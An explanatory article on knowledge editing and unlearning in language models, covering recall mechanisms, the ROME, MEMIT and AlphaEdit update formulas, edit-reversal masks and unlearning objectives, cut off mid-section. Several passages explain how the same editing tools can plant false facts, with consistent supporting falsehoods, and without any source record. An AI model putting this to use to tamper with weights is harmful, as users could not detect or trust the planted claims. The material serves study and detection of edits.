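# Provenance and justification of facts in language models after editing or unlearning

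## Facts, sources and reasons in a language model

A language model is a program that computes how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next in a piece of text. Given "The chancellor of Germany is", a well-trained model usually continues with the right name, without looking anything up. The model stores what it has learned about Germany in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers usually write a fact like this as a triple of subject, relation and object, in this case (Germany, chancellor, Friedrich Merz).

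Some of the facts a language model stores go out of date. Others were wrong in the training text or came from text the developer had no right to use. Developers can deal with such facts through knowledge editing or unlearning, without training a new model. An edit gives the model a new object for one subject and relation. Unlearning tries to make the model behave as if it had never learned certain data or a certain fact. After either change, the model can answer as fluently as before, and nothing in the answer shows where it came from or whether someone changed the stored fact. A stored fact's provenance is where it came from, and its justification is what entitles anyone to rely on it.

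### From prompt to answer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to each vector. In the notation that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) use in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the vector of token *i* after layer *ℓ* is

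$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. The term *a* comes from attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For example, attention lets the vector at "is" use information from the vector at "Germany". The term *m* comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next word.

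A fact can be pictured as an association stored in the MLP's second matrix. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares directions in the residual stream to sliders, each standing for some property. When the tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together, the first matrix raises a *Michael Jordan* slider, and the second matrix then raises *plays basketball*. In the simplest case, a single weight holds the association. Real models spread each property over many neurons, but the association is still in the weights. Beckmann prefers the name "feature recall" to the usual "factual recall", partly because the association can be false. A model that learned the wrong sport for Jordan would retrieve it by the same multiplication.

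To find the order of steps by which GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021) recall a fact, Geva and colleagues blocked parts of the computation and measured how the answer changed. First, the early MLP layers add information associated with the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. By the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 words that best matched this vector were words that Wikipedia uses about the subject. Next, information about the relation reaches the final token of the prompt. Attention then extracts the matching attribute from the subject's vector, a pattern they saw in about 70% of predictions. When they stopped the final token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. On this account, the vector at "Germany" would accumulate information about the country, and "chancellor" would select the name.

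Where a language model recalls facts depends on the model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran similar tests on 17 models. In the GPT and LLaMA families, the early MLP layers mattered most, as earlier work had found. In models built on Qwen, the early attention layers mattered more. The Qwen result needs some caution because two of the methods disagreed. Restoring the early attention layers in a disrupted run helped recall a great deal, but cutting the same layers out hardly hurt it. Only a third, coarser method, which set the output of five consecutive layers to zero, supported the larger role for attention.

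### How the fact got there

Training is the repeated adjustment of a model's weights. A training program feeds the model a batch of text and checks how much probability the model gave to the words that came next. It then computes the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower this probability. It adjusts all the weights slightly to make the text more likely, then goes on to the next batch.

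Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model learns and forgets individual facts. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, a model with public training data, and continued training with added passages on invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, which the earlier data could not have covered. In one setup, they inserted the same passage ten times, 100 training steps apart. Each time, the probability of the right completion jumped, then fell as training continued on other text. On their interpretation, a model retains a fact when the increases come often enough to outpace the declines. Paraphrases of the passage produced smaller increases than verbatim repeats but slower forgetting, and by step 2,000 both had reached about the same level.

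The link between fact and document is already hard to follow at this point. Each update in these experiments combined 128 or 2,048 stretches of text into one change to the weights. The training program also carries part of each gradient into later updates, so Chang and colleagues allowed 50 steps for one passage to have its full effect. The weights hold the sum of all these changes, and nobody can recover the individual changes from that sum.

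Counting the documents that state a fact also doesn't show which of them the model learned it from. *LMEnt* (2025), a project that tracks what models learn from their training data, found that how often a fact occurs does not alone determine whether a model learns it. Learning may also depend on when the fact first appears and which names the text uses for the people and places in it.

### Editing and unlearning

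An edit is usually written (*s*, *r*, *o* → *o′*), meaning that a new object replaces the old one while the subject and relation stay the same. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the prompt "The chancellor of Germany is" as an example, with the object changed from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. This edit is true, but a model that finished training before Merz became chancellor on 6 May 2025 (according to the German news site news.de, on its page *Friedrich Merz*) could not have learned it. Many editing methods compute an update *W_N* and add it to one of the model's MLP matrices, *W*, so that the new matrix is *W′* = *W* + *W_N*.

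A second edit, (Marie Curie, discovered, radium → krypton), replaces a true statement with a false one. Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium in 1898, and William Ramsay and Morris Travers discovered krypton the same year. But the editing program receives a prompt and a target word, as it did for the chancellor, performs the same computation, and adds the same kind of update to the same kind of matrix. Its input has no field for a source. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that the standard datasets for testing these methods also omit this information. A typical request pairs "The Space Needle is in" with "London" and includes nothing about who wants the change or on what evidence.

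Hase and colleagues observe that almost all evaluations of editing methods measure how well a method turns a true answer into a false one, although the practical purpose is mostly the reverse. They also note that earlier work found it easier to insert falsehoods than to correct mistakes. High scores on these tests are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a method can repair a model. They are fairly direct evidence that someone could use the same tools to plant misinformation, a worry that Youssef and colleagues raise.

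Unlearning starts from data. The definition that Yoon, Jun and No (2026) defend in *Position* has four ingredients: the full training set *D*; the forget set *F*, which is the part of *D* to remove; the retain set *R*, which is everything else; and the retrained model, which is what a developer would get by training from scratch on *R* alone. Since training involves chance, the comparison is between probability distributions. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same distribution as retrained models, and approximate if

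$$\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \le \tau$$

where Θ′ is the model after unlearning, Θ_R the retrained model, 𝓛 the distribution of each, Dist some measure of the distance between distributions, and τ the tolerance. One could of course simply retrain. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes retraining as the gold standard and also as impractical for large models or frequent requests.

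Yoon and colleagues list the reasons for such requests: European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, authors have sued OpenAI and Meta over copyright, and contracts restrict what companies may do with data. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* adds that a model may have learned from erroneous data, in which case unlearning and editing begin to serve the same purpose.

Under this definition, unlearning a document does not necessarily remove the facts it states. Suppose a newspaper demands the removal of its one article on Merz's election. Thousands of other articles in the retain set state the same fact, so the retrained model would still name Merz, and a model that has properly unlearned the article should too. Much of the literature also uses "unlearning" for removing a fact. Yoon and colleagues object to this usage because a fact does not determine what else the model should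 forget with it. For example, it is unclear whether a model that forgets that Paris is the capital of France should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. Given a forget set, the retrained model's behavior would settle the question, but when the target is a fact, somebody has to choose. The wider usage is still unlikely to go away. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference for models of this size, and sets a looser goal, that the model should no longer hold the content of the forget set but should keep the rest.

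### Three kinds of provenance

*PROV-Overview* (World Wide Web Consortium, 2013) defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which others can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. For a fact in a language model, provenance has three separate parts. Entailing documents state or imply the fact. Influential documents caused the model to learn it, meaning that training on them measurably raised the probability of the answer. The change record shows which edit or unlearning run altered the fact, who made the change, when, and on what evidence.

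A database can record the evidence for an entry, the source it was copied from and the changes made to it. In a table of heads of government, for example, the row for Germany might list "Friedrich Merz", with one column citing the parliamentary record of his election and another naming the news feed from which a clerk copied the entry. A log might show that the clerk replaced "Olaf Scholz" on 7 May 2025. The evidence and the source will nearly always agree, since clerks copy names from documents that contain them. In a language model, the text that supports a fact can differ from the text from which the model learned it. An article stating outright that Merz is chancellor may have had little effect on the weights, while many articles that merely mention Merz and the Chancellery together may have contributed most of what the model learned.

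The weight matrix has no such columns, and it does not keep facts as separate as a database keeps its rows. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes experiments that trained facts into a model one after another and then asked about the earlier ones. When the model could no longer answer, it often gave the object of the newest fact instead, in 68.8% of the answers across 54 failed cases. Yet when the training consisted of repeated statements, the sentence expressing the lost fact kept about 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. The sample is small, but these results suggest that a model can answer with a newer fact while the older one is still partly stored.

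Asking the model for its source does not fill the gap. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) examines how a model attributes its answers when it is given a document. Asked for the capital of France, the model answers "Paris" whether the document supports the answer or is irrelevant to it, and it attributes the answer to the document in the first case and to its own knowledge in the second. This distinction is useful, but the model's "own knowledge" covers the entire training set and every edit since. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to have models cite the training documents behind their knowledge, which required special training.

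Edits and unlearning also differ in the provenance they start with and the traces they leave in the model. An unlearning request, in the strict sense, consists of documents, so it must identify the sources at issue, while an edit request need not mention any. An edit adds an update to the matrix, which an investigator might later find. Exact unlearning, by definition, produces models that no test could distinguish from models that never saw the data, so any record of it must be kept outside the model.

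### Two questions of justification

Suppose a model says Merz is chancellor. A citation would give the user grounds for relying on the answer, and *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024) notes that the lack of citations makes the output of ordinary models hard to fact-check. A track record would also give grounds. If a model has been right about heads of government 98 times out of 100, it is reasonable to place some trust in its next answer, even without a source. But a track record only covers the process that produced it. If somebody has since edited the model, the 98 correct answers are evidence about the model before the edit, and the user has no way to notice the change.

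The rest of what a model has stored may also support or contradict its answer. Merz leads the Christian Democrats and Scholz is a Social Democrat. If an edited model gives Merz as chancellor but the Social Democrats as the chancellor's party, the edited fact is true but conflicts with what else the model has stored. The conflict is greater in the Curie example, because krypton is an inert gas and nearly everything written about her concerns radioactivity. Philosophers disagree about how much such mutual support contributes to justification, and there is some doubt about whether it is fair to expect it of a language model. Hase and colleagues note that if a model is more like a database than an agent with beliefs, its developers are to blame for any inconsistency in it. They leave the question open because developers also train chat models to be truthful and consistent, which people don't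 expect of a database.

The two questions can have opposite answers. A developer who changes a model's answer from Scholz to Merz based on the parliamentary record, and publishes the log, gives users excellent reason to believe the new answer, even if half of the model's other associations still point to Scholz. Someone else could insert the false claim about Curie and krypton, along with a hundred supporting falsehoods about her laboratory, notebooks and Nobel Prizes. The model would then be consistent on the subject, but users would have no reason to believe the claim.

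## How an edit changes a stored fact

The arithmetic behind the chancellor and Curie edits is short enough to work through by hand. One widely used version is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues presented in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They built it partly to test an idea about where GPT models store facts: if they had found the right place, they should be able to change a fact there directly.

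"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", the paper that introduced ROME, chose where to edit by testing GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual prompts. Adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. The paper then restored single vectors from the undisturbed run, and restoring the one at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came through the MLP layers, so ROME edits the second matrix of one MLP layer in the middle of the model.

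### Key, value, update

Meng and colleagues treat this matrix, *W*, as a memory that turns keys into values. A key is an input vector that identifies the subject, and its value is the output vector that carries what the model has stored about that subject. They assume that training has brought *WK* as close to *V* as possible, where the columns of *K* are all the stored keys and the columns of *V* are the matching values. An edit adds one more pair, *k\** and *v\**.

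To find *k\** for Marie Curie, the program has the model generate 50 short random texts and puts her name after each. It records the vector that enters *W* at the last token of the name and averages the 50 results, so that the key depends mainly on the name rather than the words before it. GPT models process text from left to right, so the words after the name don't affect this vector. The key is therefore the same in "Marie Curie discovered" and "Marie Curie was born in". Both prompts trigger the edit, so the value must change only the answer about her discovery.

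To find *v\**, the program leaves all the weights alone. It replaces the output of the MLP layer at "Curie" with a trial vector *z* and adjusts *z* by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

*p* is the prompt "Marie Curie discovered", *x_j* is one of the random texts, *o\** is the word "krypton", and *p′* is the prompt "Marie Curie is a". *P* is the model's normal probability, and *P_z* is its probability with the trial vector in place. The logarithmic term falls as "krypton" becomes more likely. *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It rises if the model starts to complete "Marie Curie is a" differently, so the edited model should still call her a physicist. No other term in this objective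 preserves what the model has stored about her.

Finally, the program looks for a new matrix *W′* that satisfies *W′k\** = *v\** exactly and otherwise keeps *W′K* as close to *V* as it can. The solution is

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)^T k^*}$$

where *C* = *KKᵀ* is the (uncentred) covariance of the keys, which describes the directions that keys commonly take.

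The derivation starts from *WC* = *VKᵀ*, which holds because *W* was already the best fit. Adding the new constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives *W′C* = *VKᵀ* + Λ*k\*ᵀ*. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (*W′* − *W*)*C* = Λ*k\*ᵀ*, and multiplying by the inverse of *C* gives the update. The requirement *W′k\** = *v\** then determines Λ, which is the gap between the wanted value and the current one, divided by a scalar. The update is called "rank-one" because it is one column of numbers times one row. This unusual regularity can help an investigator recover the edit from the matrix's singular values.

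The calculation uses no source document for the new fact. The model itself generates the random texts. The only outside text is the sample of Wikipedia from which Meng and colleagues estimate *C*. They use the same *C* for every edit to that layer. It describes keys in general and provides no evidence about Curie or krypton.

An edit can also produce statements that nobody requested. Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, and the edited GPT-2 XL then wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. They warn that a successfully edited model will guess plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence. Such a claim has unusually poor provenance because no training document states it and a change record would list only the edit about medicine.

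### An edit to a two-by-two matrix

Real keys and values have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show what happens to other facts. Let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. Let *k\** = (1, 0) and *v\** = (0, 1). Before the edit, *W* turns the key (1, 0) into (1, 0). The gap between the wanted and the current value is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the denominator is 1, so

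$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as intended. It also changes the value of a second key, (0.6, 0.8), which belongs to an unrelated subject, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). This unintended change happens because the second key points partly in the same direction as *k\**, so it receives 0.6 of the update. A key with no overlap, such as (0, 1), keeps its old value.

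The covariance matrix *C* is meant to limit this damage. Suppose keys like (0.6, 0.8) are common in ordinary text, so that *C* = [[4.24, 4.32], [4.32, 6.76]]. The same edit then moves the second key's value only to about (0.51, 0.89), but it moves the value of the rarer key (0.8, −0.6) further than it did when *C* was the identity matrix. ROME protects facts whose keys resemble those in the Wikipedia sample, partly by allowing larger changes to facts about subjects that rarely appear there.

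A single edit usually does little damage in real models. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements, each with ten prompts about similar subjects whose answers should not change. GPT-2 XL gave the right object a higher probability than the false one on 78.1% of these neighbouring prompts before editing and on 75.4% afterwards. Their test of whether the edit worked also compared two probabilities. ROME passed it nearly every time, and 96.4% of the time on paraphrases. To pass, the model has to give "krypton" a higher probability than "radium", which is easier than writing a correct sentence about krypton.

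### Many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact into one layer. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands of facts together. Its update to a layer is

$$\Delta = R K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - WK_1$$

where *K*₁ holds the keys of all the new facts, *M*₁ holds their wanted values, and *R* is the gap between these and what the matrix currently returns. *C*₀ is the covariance of the old keys multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000, which determines how much the old facts count against the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the main difference from ROME. ROME makes the new pair an exact constraint, while MEMIT treats new and old pairs alike as targets and minimises the total squared error. It can therefore miss some of the new values slightly.

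MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first computes the vector that the last of these layers should produce at the subject's final token. It then updates the layers in order, starting with the lowest. The update to layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between the last layer's current output and the target vector, the update to layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the update to layer 8 closes the rest. MEMIT reruns the model after each update because changing one layer alters the input to every later layer.

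After MEMIT edited 10,000 facts in GPT-J, the model gave the new answer for 96.7% of them, and its accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed. After the same number of ROME edits, made one after another, it gave the new answer for 21.0%, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

The formula uses all the old keys and values, but nobody has them. The MEMIT paper acknowledges that pretraining is opaque and substitutes an average over sample text. The program can therefore preserve the old facts only in aggregate and cannot list which ones it is preserving. Its one rule for new facts is that a batch may not assign two different objects to the same subject and relation. A batch that has Curie discovering both radium and krypton breaks the rule, but a batch with only the false krypton claim passes, because the rule checks only whether the requests are consistent with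 each other.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a projection to the formula. Let *K*₀ contain the keys to be preserved, again estimated from sample text. AlphaEdit multiplies the update by a matrix *P* chosen so that *PK*₀ = 0, which gives

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

Ideally, the preserved keys return exactly the same values as before, however large the update is. Real keys usually have some component in every direction, so in practice the method uses directions in which those components are very small.

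The small example shows the tradeoff in each method. Suppose AlphaEdit must preserve the key (0.6, 0.8) and still produce the target value exactly, while MEMIT weights the old keys and the new one equally.

| | Value for (1, 0), wanted: (0, 1) | Value for (0.6, 0.8) | Value for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| ROME | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) | (0, 1) |
| MEMIT | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 1.1) | (0, 1) |
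| AlphaEdit | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.75, 0.25) |

AlphaEdit leaves the protected key's value unchanged, but its update changes the value for (0, 1), which ROME did not change. A real matrix has far more than two dimensions, though each protected direction leaves fewer available for edits.

### Whether the old fact is still there

These formulas describe an edit as writing a new value over an old one. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT mostly suppress the old fact instead, leaving it in the weights but stopping the model from outputting it. The paper starts from earlier research suggesting that models can retrieve a fact through several routes, and that later layers can compensate when an earlier one fails. If so, it is odd that changing one or a few layers would be enough to replace a fact.

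Their test used a binary mask, a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry deletes every weight where the mask has a zero. They trained a single mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits, using each fact's own edited matrix. They trained it to make the old object more likely than the new one again while deleting few weights and keeping the model's behavior close to the original. If each edit depended on its own weights, a mask trained on some facts should have little effect on the edits of others.

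Holmov and colleagues trained a separate mask, which deletes some of a layer's weights, for each method on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion weights) and Qwen-2.5 (7 billion). They counted an edit as reversed if the old object again had a higher probability than the new one. On edits not used in training, the masks reversed 82%, 79% and 68% of ROME edits in the three models, respectively. For MEMIT, where they inserted 1,000 facts as one batch and masked a single layer, the figures were 74%, 78% and 70%. On a stricter test, the model's top answer matched that of the unedited model in 60% to 78% of cases. The masks deleted between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the layer. The ROME masks also worked on ten kinds of relation that were missing from training, reversing 77% of the edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2.

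The researchers measured how much each layer contributed to the answer's score to see what the masks were undoing. In GPT-2 XL, the layer ROME edited contributed about 35 times as much as it normally would, and attention in the later layers then drew heavily on this signal. In LLaMA-3.2, the surge in attention came later, around layers 19 to 21. The MLP layers after the edited one behaved much as they had before the edit, which the researchers interpret as the old fact still being processed. Applying the mask removed the surge in attention and largely restored the original pattern.

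They then kept the mask active while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that the excess attention is necessary for an edit to succeed. ROME clearly relies on the blocked weights, but "necessary" is a little strong, since 38% of the edits succeeded without them.

The amplified signal also means that a user who took high probability as a sign of good evidence would trust the inserted false facts more than the original true ones. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave its original facts an average probability of 0.045, while the edited model gave the inserted ones 0.87. The same pattern appeared in LLaMA-3.2, though all its probabilities were tiny.

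How much this proves about suppression depends on what "the old fact" means. ROME's equation guarantees that the edited matrix returns *v\** for *k\**, so the new value has replaced the old one within that matrix. The rest of the model is unchanged, and anyone who had kept the update could subtract it to recover the original model exactly, so it is not surprising that an edit can be reversed. But one mask, made without knowledge of a particular fact, can restore that fact, which is hard to explain unless much of what the model needs to recall it survived the edit. The masks failed to reverse 18% to 32% of edits. Some of those edits may have erased the old fact, or the masks may have been imperfect, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

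Holmov and colleagues also tested only two methods. They did not test AlphaEdit or editors in which a second network predicts the weight change, and they analysed the mechanism only in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents, which can change a model much more broadly, could leave the old fact in a different state.

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Anatomy of an Edit*. They split the log-probability of an answer into contributions from each layer and compared these before and after editing, using four editing methods and 120 edits on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. Attention in the middle and later layers contributed most to promoting the new object, while attention and MLP layers together suppressed the old one. In Holmov and colleagues' account, by contrast, the MLP layers mostly function as they did before the edit. The two papers measured contributions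 differently, and the masking experiment is stronger evidence about cause because Cao and colleagues observed the model without blocking any part of it.

In-context editing, one of the four methods, puts the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights, so the old fact remains in the model. Yet its pattern resembled those of ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning. This shows that a model can produce the pattern without losing any stored information, though it doesn't prove that the old fact also survives a ROME edit.

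If the old fact survives, some prompts should bring it back. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) use the term "superficial editing" for cases where a model gets near-perfect scores on the usual tests but reverts to the old answer when a prompt is designed to draw it out. They traced the problem to the vector at the subject's last token in the earlier layers and to particular attention heads in the later ones. Cao and colleagues report a similar result with prompts that cast doubt on the edited fact. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 1.00 out of 1 when they asked for the fact directly, but 0.36 and 0.07 on two tests that used such prompts.

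If a model's error is only suppressed, a differently worded question may still return it. This is a risk for someone correcting the model, but it helps someone who suspects tampering and wants to recover the original answers. Holmov and colleagues' masks restored many original answers without a list of which facts had changed, although training the masks required thousands of edits made with the same method on the same model.

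### Whether edits work in ordinary use

Edited models can fail even without a hostile prompt. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a test called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three established question-answering datasets. One question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the target answer is "Horacio Coppola". They edited Llama-2-7b-chat on questions it had answered wrongly, one edit at a time, then asked it the same questions under realistic conditions. The success rate averaged 38.5% across six editing methods, with ROME at 58.5% and MEMIT at 55.2%. Under the usual tests, the average was about 96%.

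The usual tests are easier in several ways. Most use teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that this means feeding the model the question together with the correct answer and having it predict every word of the answer in a single pass. The model therefore predicts "Coppola" after being given "Horacio", and can earn partial credit for the surname even if it would have got the first name wrong. The tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, so they don't score anything the model would have written afterwards.

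Yang and colleagues changed these conditions separately on Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 of the questions. The table puts their results in sequence to show how the success rate falls, and each row keeps the changes in the rows above it. FT-M is a fine-tuning method.

| Test condition | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Task instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
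| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| The output runs until the model stops | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

Success rates fell most when the model was allowed to finish its answer. Some edited models gave the right name but kept repeating it. Others added something false, such as one that answered "April 1st" and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Repetition is a failure of fluency and is weak evidence about whether the fact changed, so the last row probably understates how often the edits stored the new fact. That row is still the closest to what a user would see. Success rates also depend on the choice of questions. On CounterFact, ROME succeeded between 84% and 88% of the time in the realistic test, depending on the model.

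Rewording the question lowers the success rate further. On paraphrased QAEdit questions, ROME's realistic success rate was between 41% and 57%, far below the 96.4% for paraphrases in its original evaluation, which compared two probabilities. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, attribute such failures to the key. In a model that reads from left to right, the edit attaches to the subject as it appears after certain kinds of text, and a question reaches the edit only if it produces a similar key. A reverse question, such as "Who discovered krypton?", may not mention Curie, the subject of the edit.

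Guo and colleagues compared left-to-right language models with diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In a diffusion model, the vector at the subject already includes the wording of the relation. By fitting an edit to many partly hidden versions of a statement, in both directions, they raised accuracy on reverse questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in one model. Published editing methods for left-to-right models gained less than three points. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from how the model processes text, and a better choice of *v\** is unlikely to remove it.

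Repeated editing causes another problem because each update slightly changes other values, including those that earlier edits inserted. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that accuracy on neighbouring facts declined continuously as MEMIT made up to 2,000 edits to GPT-J, one at a time. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 consecutive edits, and ROME's fell to 0.1%.

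AlphaEdit's projection is meant to prevent such damage, and it helps in some models. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) tested it with 3,000 CounterFact edits. Llama3-8B gave 80.3% of the new answers after AlphaEdit, compared with 15.4% after ROME, but only 15.8% of its predictions on prompts outside the edits stayed the same. Qwen2.5-7B gave none of the new answers after AlphaEdit. *KLOD* presents a rival method, and these scores used teacher forcing, which tends to overstate an editor's success. The rival method, a form of fine-tuning that stops raising the new answer's probability once it is high enough, kept 99.7% of the edits on Llama3-8B but changed more than half of the predictions that should have stayed the same.

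A change record also can't show whether an earlier edit still works after later ones. Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 100 facts into Llama-3-8b in five batches of 20. The first batch worked well initially, but its success rate dropped sharply as they added later batches. A complete log would still list all 20 edits in that batch, with their dates and evidence, even though the model had stopped giving many of the answers. Developers have to retest old edits after each new one to know what the model will now say.

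## What unlearning removes and what it leaves

Editing inserts a specified new answer, whereas unlearning aims to match a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. Developers usually don't have that retrained model, so they fine-tune the existing one towards a substitute goal, which can differ a good deal from the real goal.

Researchers can measure the difference between an unlearned model and a retrained one on small artificial tasks. The best-known of these, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. A researcher can fine-tune one model on all 200 authors and another on only 180, which then serves as the retrained model for the other 20. None of the unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried made a model behave as if it had never seen the forgotten authors.

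### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, adjusting the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where *x* is a prompt, *y* is the answer the forget set gives for it, *P*_θ is the model's probability with weights θ, and 𝔼 is an average over the forget set *F*. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, describe the reasoning: training raised these probabilities, so lowering them should roughly undo the training. It can't undo the training exactly, because each original update mixed many documents and started from weights the model no longer has.

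The objective pushes the probability of every forget-set answer towards zero, and the loss has no lower bound. Cutting a probability from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the loss by 2.3, and cutting it from 0.05 to 0.005 lowers the loss by another 2.3. Nothing in the formula stops the probability from falling below the retrained model's level. Zhang and colleagues analysed a simple classifier and found that the gradient stays about the same size even after the model has stopped giving the answer, so the weights keep moving at a steady rate.

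On TOFU, the model came slightly closer to the retrained model, then moved rapidly away. Its general performance fell to zero and it wrote gibberish, an outcome called catastrophic collapse. Stopping early helps, but the experiments showed no pattern in when to stop.

### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' remedy. They adapted it from a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. NPO treats each forget-set answer as a worse response and leaves out the better one. Its loss is

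$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where *P*₀ is the model's probability before unlearning and β is a positive number the developer chooses. The gradient is the same as for gradient ascent, except that each example now has a weight:

$$w = \frac{2P_\theta^{\beta}}{P_\theta^{\beta}+P_0^{\beta}}$$

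At the start, the two probabilities are equal, so *w* is 1. With β = 1, once an answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, *w* is about 0.02 and the example has almost no further effect. With β = 0.1, *w* is still 0.77 at that point. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

NPO therefore pushes answers in the same direction, but pushes less as their probability falls relative to the old model's. The formula doesn't include the retrained model's probability, so NPO treats two answers that started equally likely the same way, even if the retrained model could guess one easily and the other not at all.

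Zhang and colleagues got their best results by adding a retain loss, which is ordinary training on examples from the retain set. They judged success with a statistical test that compares how much probability the unlearned and retrained models give to correct answers relative to incorrect ones. They counted a *p*-value above 0.05 as success, which is a fairly weak standard because a high *p*-value only means that the test found no clear difference. When forgetting 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method to stay above 0.05 while keeping the model's general performance largely intact. Its answers about forgotten authors were fluent but had the wrong details. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) reports that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO does, which may be a drawback of NPO's gentler updates.

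### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the vectors inside the model instead of on its answers. Its loss can be written as

$$\mathcal{L}_{RMU}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\,\|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\|^2$$

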